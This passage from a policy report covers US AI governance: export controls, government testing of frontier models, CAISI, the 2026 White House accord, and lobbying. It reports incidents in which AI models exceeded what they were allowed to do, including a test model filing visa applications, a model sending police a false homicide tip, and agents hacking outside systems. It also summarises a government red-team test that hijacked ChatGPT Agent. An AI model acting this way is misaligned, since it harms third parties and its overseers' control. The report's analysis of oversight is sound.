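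In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) applied this argument to China. He identified photolithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or less (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, though some of the related research took place in the United States. He proposed that all three countries restrict exports together, because an American ban alone would have left China free to buy the machines from the Dutch and Japanese companies.

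Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips for its most advanced AI, not to stop it from buying them. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) again discussed the security benefits of that dependence. Toner still finds this part of the argument "really solid". In her view, the policy would not antagonise China much because it could go on buying what its economy needed, while the United States and its allies would keep a strategic advantage.

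### How attention moved from machines to chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then sold China slightly slower chips, which the Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI models. The government extended the rules to many more chips and machines in October 2023, and made further large changes in December 2024 and January 2025 (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025).

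The last of Biden's measures, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put complex limits on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, a 2025 commentary from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

By then most of the debate was about chips. Nvidia was lobbying to sell more of them to China, and opponents of export controls argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, its Chinese competitor. Supporters replied that a ban would change little because China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its own chip industry. Toner said in September 2025 that she had not seen very good answers to the empirical question of which side was right. China had just blocked some Nvidia chips, which she thought might be a bargaining tactic. That December, Trump announced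 that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

Controls on chip-making equipment received less attention, though Toner thinks the case for them is stronger. American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold more than 90% of the world market for this equipment, according to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*. But their governments do not coordinate enforcement well, and companies often receive licences to sell to China. American toolmakers, by contrast, complain that the rules are too strict on them. *Export Control Loopholes*, the Foundation for American Innovation's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, says the rules often bind American companies tightly when their foreign competitors are free to sell.

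In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act to close some of these gaps. The bill would ban the sale and servicing of critical tools for advanced chip factories in China, but let factories there under American or allied control keep operating. CNAS (2026), which favours the bill, notes that it covers deep ultraviolet immersion lithography, which is older than extreme ultraviolet, and some etching machines. A general argument about chokepoints has to be worked out in this much detail before it can become legislative text.

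The largest recent change was a rule on rented computing power that took effect on 19 November 2026. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in a data centre in another country. The rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that sales to foreign data centres would face much more scrutiny.

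The rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Many American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. Chip factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest controls.

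Within a year, the administration had made it easier for China to buy some chips but harder for it to rent them. It isn't obvious that one strategy explains both changes.

The government also wrote the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 15 November that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). A researcher who had spent years getting to know the specialists at BIS may have been briefing the wrong office.

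### What CSET's research can be shown to have caused

CSET had a way to reach the people who made the decision. Its director, Jason Matheny, sat on the National Security Commission on AI. The commission called for joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan, which was very close to what Khan had proposed fifteen months earlier. Matheny then moved to the White House, and the government restricted chip-making equipment in 2022. Toner said that CSET had identified the equipment as a chokepoint in 2019 and "that has been controlled", without saying whether CSET's work led to the controls.

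But officials were already moving in this direction before CSET opened. By 2018, the first Trump administration had acted against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the administration had also been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to stop ASML from shipping an extreme ultraviolet machine, the most important chipmaking machine, to China.

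The 2022 rules also departed from CSET's plan by restricting chips as well as machines, which cut off some of the imports on which Khan had wanted China to depend. One could argue that China's dependence gives the government leverage only if it is willing to cut off supplies, but officials following CSET's advice would probably have left more of the chip trade alone.

In 2019 many people in Washington believed that skilled immigrants helped the economy but were purely a risk to national security, since they might take secrets home. In early work on immigration, CSET's researchers found large security benefits as well, because American technology relies heavily on people born abroad. Toner said that immigrants make up at least 30% or 40% of the relevant groups of workers, and more than half of some. The Trump administration has nevertheless made it harder for such people to come, which she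 considers one of the most damaging things it has done to American competitiveness.

The same think tank did both pieces of research at about the same time, presumably to a similar standard. Officials acted on the research that supported a tougher line on China and ignored the research that supported more immigration. These two cases suggest, but can't prove, that what officials already wanted generally matters more than the quality of the evidence.

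CSET probably helped the government decide which machines to restrict and which allies it needed, and gave supporters a detailed public argument to cite. This mattered because restricting the wrong machines would have hurt American companies for no benefit. There is little evidence that CSET caused the United States to restrict China's chip industry in the first place.

### Where the process breaks down

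Research can't show whether a policy is working if officials haven't agreed on what it is for. Toner described how the stated purpose of the chip controls kept changing. At first officials talked about China's military and its human rights abuses. But drones use small onboard chips rather than data-centre chips, and facial recognition doesn't need huge computing clusters. Officials then said they wanted to stop China from building very advanced AI, which fits the controls much better. By 2025 David Sacks was defining victory over China as a larger share of the chip market, a definition under which every chip Nvidia sells to China counts as a success.

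Proposals to rent computing power to other countries instead of selling them chips ran into the same difficulty. Researchers at CNAS and elsewhere had argued for renting in 2025 because an American provider can cut off a customer who misuses a rented chip. Toner thought it a good compromise if the government wanted to earn money from Chinese customers while watching what they did, but renting made no sense if the government wanted China to have as little computing power as possible. The November 2026 rule suggests that the second aim has gained support, at least for now.

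Experts also disagree about the results of the controls on machines, partly for this reason. IAPS says they have significantly set back China's efforts to make AI chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that Chinese factories are replacing American machines with ones from China and other countries, which leaves American toolmakers with less money for research. Both could be true. The controls aren't the only reason for China's investment, though, because China was subsidising its toolmakers long before. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

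Enforcement is a more ordinary problem, and possibly a bigger one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. Huawei has allegedly used front companies to order more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Toner pointed out that Huawei then presented its products as evidence of its own progress. This affects research as well as policy, because an analyst who doesn't know where the chips came from may conclude that the controls failed to slow Chinese manufacturing, when nobody applied them properly.

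She says limited staff and attention are partly why the controls on machines are weak. A think tank can identify the right machine to restrict, but it can't inspect shipments or refuse licences. Researchers also have less incentive to study licensing than to propose something new, though much of the policy's success depends on licensing.

The last problem is timing, because governments often write rules that rely on technical methods nobody has developed yet. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) found this by comparing policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China with the state of research. For example, Biden's executive order required companies to report very large models, but nobody had a way to check whether a company had left one out. The order and the EU's AI Act both called for safety testing, although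 no tests existed for many risks. Reuel and colleagues wanted researchers to work on these gaps and governments to hire more people who could spot them before a rule was final.

Sometimes officials leave no time for outside evidence. The November 2026 rule on remote access was an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Exporters had to comply on the day of publication, four days after BIS first released the text. That was hardly enough time for a university to write the kind of well-sourced comment that Tran and colleagues describe.

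## What government gets from the companies: information, testing and promises

Even with more time to comment, outside experts could say little about the newest AI models, because they can't study unreleased models. Officials are mostly in the same position. A company can run a new model for months before anyone else sees it, and the company keeps the records of what went wrong. The government usually learns about the model and any problems with it from the company.

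On 8 October 2026, for example, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had been applying for visas. The model had filled in the public form on the department's website once in May and 19 times in August. The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department learned where the applications had come from only when Anthropic called. Anthropic itself had not found out until late September, so a developer doesn't always know what its models are doing either.

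Since 2023, two administrations have tried to get more of this information through public promises, agreements to test models and a reporting rule, which was the only one of the three with legal force.

### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later.

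The most important promise was to test new models before release by having people inside and outside the company try to make the models do harmful things. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to publish a report on what each significant new model could and couldn't do. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four promises were to encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, study harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as disease.

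The testing promise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. The companies said they would keep their promises until laws on the same subjects took effect, but they faced no specific penalty if they didn't.

It isn't entirely clear what the companies promised the government itself. The published text said that independent experts would do some of the testing, but did not say that officials would get access. But Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the companies had agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. He said the tests were mainly to check whether the models could help people with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Reich had not taken part in the negotiations, but the government did later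 sign agreements of this kind.

### A reporting rule based on a Korean War law

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some of this compulsory. Ben Buchanan, who had come to the White House from CSET, was one of its chief architects, according to Reich. RAND staff had also supplied ideas for the order.

Under the order, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also had to report its safety test results, who held the model's weights and how it protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

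The main threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, was high. If an advanced chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a company would need to run 20,000 of them for nearly five months to reach it. No model on the market was thought to have done so when Biden signed the order, so he was aiming at the next generation of models.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. A company that refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year. Earlier administrations had used this power to survey defence suppliers. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies and that he was stretching it to supervise a commercial technology, but no court settled the question.

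In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The rule's one large advantage over the promises was that it applied to companies that had never signed anything, such as Elon Musk's xAI. But the government still depended on companies to report their own models, and Reuel and colleagues pointed out that nobody could check whether a company had left one out. Because Congress had not written the rule into a statute, a new president could cancel it with a signature.

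### How the government tested OpenAI's o1

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the first international AI safety summit. The institute was meant to design and run the tests the companies had agreed to. Congress had neither authorised nor funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change". Stanford lent Reich to the institute and kept paying him, so he cost the government nothing, which he said was one of his main qualifications.

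In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for publishing the results and left out the other leading developers.

The institute used its agreement with OpenAI to test o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave the institute and its British counterpart access to a version of o1 before the full release in December 2024. The two institutes tested it on cyberattacks, biology, writing software and improving AI systems. They compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

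For the American cyber test, the institute chose 40 publicly available puzzles from hacking competitions. In a typical puzzle, the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text, which proves that it succeeded. o1 solved 18 of the puzzles (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). Its 18 included three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models had solved. In the other subjects, o1 performed much like the best earlier models.

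The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released the full model on 5 December. They published a joint report on 18 December, describing their findings as preliminary. The report did not mention any change OpenAI had made because of the tests.

The tests gave the government a useful but rough comparison between o1 and models that people were already using. A lead of four puzzles out of 40 is small, and some models may have seen solutions to public puzzles during training. The government could not conclude that o1 was safe, and Reich said the staff were always careful to explain that they did not certify models. The results came out 13 days after the public could use the full model.

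In July 2025 OpenAI gave the government's testers early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf. The testers studied how it worked, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these with a way of hijacking AI agents, which let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

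The difference may come from what each test was for. The o1 test measured a general ability, which a company can't easily remove without making the product worse. OpenAI wanted to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent anyway. Cooperation works best when the company and the government want the same thing, as they did in that case.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, before the ChatGPT Agent test. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but much of the institute's work stayed the same. Reich had predicted in March that it would be as useful to Trump as it had been to Biden, because it concentrated on threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

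Lutnick also told CAISI to assess foreign AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download and test the company's models. The government therefore depends on voluntary access mainly for the models that American companies do not offer for download.

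CAISI got access to more companies' models on 5 May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as covering evaluations before release and other research. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

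Under the new agreements, companies may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions help testers because a model sold to the public will usually refuse to help with a biological weapon. A tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it, or what would happen if someone got past the safeguards.

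CAISI now had agreements with five companies, but a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, less than the $11 million a year that CSET, a single think tank, started with in 2019. If CAISI paid everyone the top salary it advertised in December 2025, $195,200, the full $10 million would cover about 51 people and leave almost nothing for computers. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

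Some members of Congress want to give CAISI more resources. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

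CAISI has had trouble keeping leaders too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. CAISI had still not resumed publishing them by early November, according to ABC News.

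In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. The first benchmark from its partnership programme came out on 28 October. Scale, a San Francisco company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Partnerships like the one with Scale let a small agency do more, but they make it rely on the industry for its measuring tools.

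### The intelligence agencies get a role

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that made the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, responsible for much of the testing. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The final version was less ambitious, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

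The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, told the agencies to set up a voluntary process within 60 days. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.
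3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in important systems, such as those of banks and hospitals.

Trump ruled out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could therefore miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. It also pointed out that the order provided no new money and that a government store of sensitive details about AI models would be an attractive target for hackers.

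Another problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision.

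There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published list of successful attacks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. But these reasons don't explain why the rules of the process also have to be secret. The administration finished the framework in August and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the public could not check what the government expected from the companies.

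### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Earlier that month, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

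Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection under the accord, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
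- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies, especially banks, manage other risks in a similar way. The arrangement could help when engineers notice a danger and nobody senior acts on it, which is a common failure. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have asked the executives why they dismissed the warnings.

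The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
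|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, eventually 16 | Six |
| Testing | By company staff and outside experts before release | Monitoring in training and use, with an outside audit of the controls |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Stop models from hacking other systems |
| Responsibility inside the company | Little detail | An internal checking team and a board committee |
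| Public information | A report on each significant new model | Not one of the four layers |
| Penalty for breaking it | None specified | None specified |

The accord is better than the 2023 commitments on how a company should run itself, and it deals with models that act on their own, which the commitments barely covered. It is weaker on public information, because the auditors report to the board. Musk's xAI signed the accord but not the commitments, while Microsoft and Amazon signed only the commitments.

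### Did the companies keep their earlier promises?

The best evidence is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

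A zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, because the researchers could score only what the company had published. But the government had asked the companies for public promises in order to build trust, and a customer or a senator couldn't tell a company that protected its models in secret from one that didn't protect them.

Some promises were also vague enough to argue about. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, about three weeks before it published a safety report. Google called the release experimental. The companies had promised in 2023 to publish a report for every significant public release, but the text did not specify how soon, or whether experimental releases counted.

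The promises became less certain after the Biden administration, which had obtained them, left office. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. In early 2025 Anthropic removed a page about the promises from its website, then said it still stood by them. No company seems to have formally renounced them.

This record suggests that the companies will do much of what they promised in the accord, especially the parts that are cheap or that they already do. It gives less reason to expect them to do the expensive parts equally well, or to show outsiders that they have.

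### From "self-policing" to "not optional"

The tone changed ten days after the signing, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and confirmed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

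The statement was therefore stronger than a voluntary promise but weaker than a law. The officials who issued it can pressure companies. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. Another, Emil Michael, is a senior official at the Pentagon, which buys AI. A company might well comply to stay on good terms with them. But when officials threaten unspecified consequences, a company can't be sure what it has to report. Companies with friends in the White House may also worry less than others.

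The administration has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, the third layer of the accord. In early November, it still had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were following the rest of the accord, according to ABC News.

CAISI would be an obvious choice for that job, but the White House has been taking closer control of it. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House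 office.

This could bring the testers more money and attention. Transformer had reported that CAISI's results seemed to have little effect when officials argued over one frontier model earlier in the year, and testers who work closer to the president may be harder to ignore. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass an AI company. There is no public evidence that it has, but outsiders would find it hard to know because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

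### Is voluntary access good enough?

The best argument for voluntary access is that the government already has it, while Congress still has not passed a law requiring tests of unreleased models. The Biden administration got its first promises from the companies within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and government staff were testing unreleased models the following year.

Voluntary access has also lasted, because companies benefit from it. Reich thought the original negotiations had been easy because a company that lets the government test its models can say that someone outside the company has checked them. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn by January 2025, when he left the institute and Trump returned to office. More companies have joined since then.

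Cooperation may also produce better information than compulsion. Engineers will probably explain more about how a system works if they expect help from the government's testers than if they expect a penalty. The science of testing is also new. Reich complained that each company made up its own tests and then presented them as responsible practice. A law passed in 2023 might have required methods that were out of date a year later.

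But companies benefit much less when a test might delay a valuable product. A developer can then leave the arrangement, or stay in it and hand the model over too late for a thorough test. Competition adds to the temptation, since a company that waits 30 days may lose customers to one that doesn't. The agreements can't solve this, because the companies most likely to be careless are also the most likely to refuse or leave.

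In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That decision may have been right, but a company that expects to lose a product after showing the government what that product can do has a reason to show less next time. A voluntary system works badly when companies that cooperate face consequences that others can avoid by not taking part.

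Changes of government also weaken these arrangements. Biden's officials set up a safety institute and a reporting rule. Trump cancelled the rule, renamed the institute twice, and gave the NSA a process focused on cyberattacks. Other dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers, could get less attention because they don't fit the current president's priorities. A company that wants to cooperate has to deal with different people and priorities every few years.

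On balance, voluntary access has helped the government learn how to test models, but it has been a poor way to make sure that the government sees the dangerous ones. A law could require every frontier developer to report serious incidents and give testers a minimum period of access, while leaving more detailed research to voluntary agreements. The federal bills now under discussion would make some testing compulsory, and California already requires companies to report certain incidents.

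Compulsory testing would need a much larger agency. Obernolte thought $20 million a year was too little for CAISI's existing responsibilities, and the centre currently gets half that. If Congress required approval for every advanced model without paying for more testers, CAISI would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

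## What the companies get from Washington, and what it costs them

AI companies let officials test their models partly because the government makes decisions worth billions of dollars to them. The companies mainly want uniform and favourable rules, permission to sell chips abroad, faster permits for data centres, and government contracts. Washington has given them a lot on chips, data centres and contracts. It has not given them a national law that replaces state rules, although some of the largest companies have wanted one since at least early 2025.

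### Chips, data centres and contracts

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion as a result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed it to sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a larger share.

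Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbyists. Nvidia spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Most of the increase came too late to explain the July decision, though it could have helped with the H200. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists the change in chip policy among the industry's rewards, but the evidence that lobbying caused it is mostly timing.

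The companies' main complaint about data centres is that permits and power take years to get. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 80,000 homes, and to find federal land for them. The next day the Energy Department named four of its own sites. But most data centres stand on private land and need local approval, which a president can't grant. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

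The companies keep lobbying anyway. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon spent more than $4 million on federal lobbying, including on data centres and the electricity grid, and Oracle spent more than $2 million, partly to lobby on power for AI data centres (Spotlight PA, 2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the best-known contracts, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. At that price, they clearly wanted a foothold in government rather than revenue. Once officials rely on a company's model, replacing it is slow and expensive, as the Pentagon found when it fell out with Anthropic.

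### The fight over state laws

A company that sells the same model everywhere would prefer one set of rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. This is called preemption, which means that a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption is most controversial when the federal government has no strong rules of its own, because it can then leave companies with hardly any rules.

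House Republicans tried the most sweeping version that May, when they put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year ban with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

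The senators were less united than they appear from the count. Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and other supporters of preemption probably did the same. But governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban, and few senators wanted to defend it in public. The industry was also divided. That June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was too long to stop the states from acting.

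Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband money left after they have paid to build networks. Bloomberg Government noted that Congress would still have to act for the policy to outlast Trump's presidency.

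An executive order can't cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and agency regulations authorised by Congress override conflicting state laws. The president can sue a state or withhold money if the law allows it, but a court has to decide whether the state law is invalid. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each step the administration has taken, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

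In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another approach, voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Federal law forbids companies to deceive customers. The administration argues that a state requires deception if it makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination, and that federal law therefore overrides the state's. The commission's draft applied this argument to laws like Colorado's AI Act, but only "to the extent" that they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The argument also depends on a strained reading of Colorado's act, which mainly required companies to look for and reduce discrimination in decisions such as hiring. A company could do much of that without making a model's answers false.

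Colorado replaced its law before any court could settle the matter. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a new version based mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but legislators had already delayed the original act once, and local businesses disliked it.

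In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The original FRONTIER Act proposed a narrower, three-year override of state laws. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the organisations and people who use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and enforce general laws. For example, a state could still punish an employer for using a biased hiring program, but it could not pass a new law requiring the developer to hire an auditor.

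Trahan's revision of 19 November would turn this into "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stronger ones in place. Companies would get much less of what they wanted, since they would still have to obey the strictest state's law. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which law is stronger. If a state required fewer incident reports than the federal government but demanded an annual audit, they would have to judge whether the state's law protected people more.

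Federal preemption of state AI laws, the industry's most expensive political goal, looks more distant than it did in the summer of 2025. By the end of November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC had won a court ruling overriding a state AI law, and Congress had not passed a preemption statute. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill furthest along there is moving towards stronger state powers.

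### How much the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

POGO also counted about $37 million in spending by the three companies since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, so they spent about as much in nine months as in the previous two years. Subtracting the other two quarters from the 2026 total of about $18.5 million leaves about $4.9 million for the first quarter.

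These totals are higher than the sums the companies report. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures for the second quarter of 2026 that add up to $4.42 million. The first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against big technology companies, add up to $3.9 million. The table compares these sums with POGO's count, in millions of dollars.

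| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Sum of the three | Derived from POGO | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.15 | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 1.0 | – | 1.9 | – | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 4.42 | 6.1 | 5.99 |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | – | 7.5 | 5.9 |

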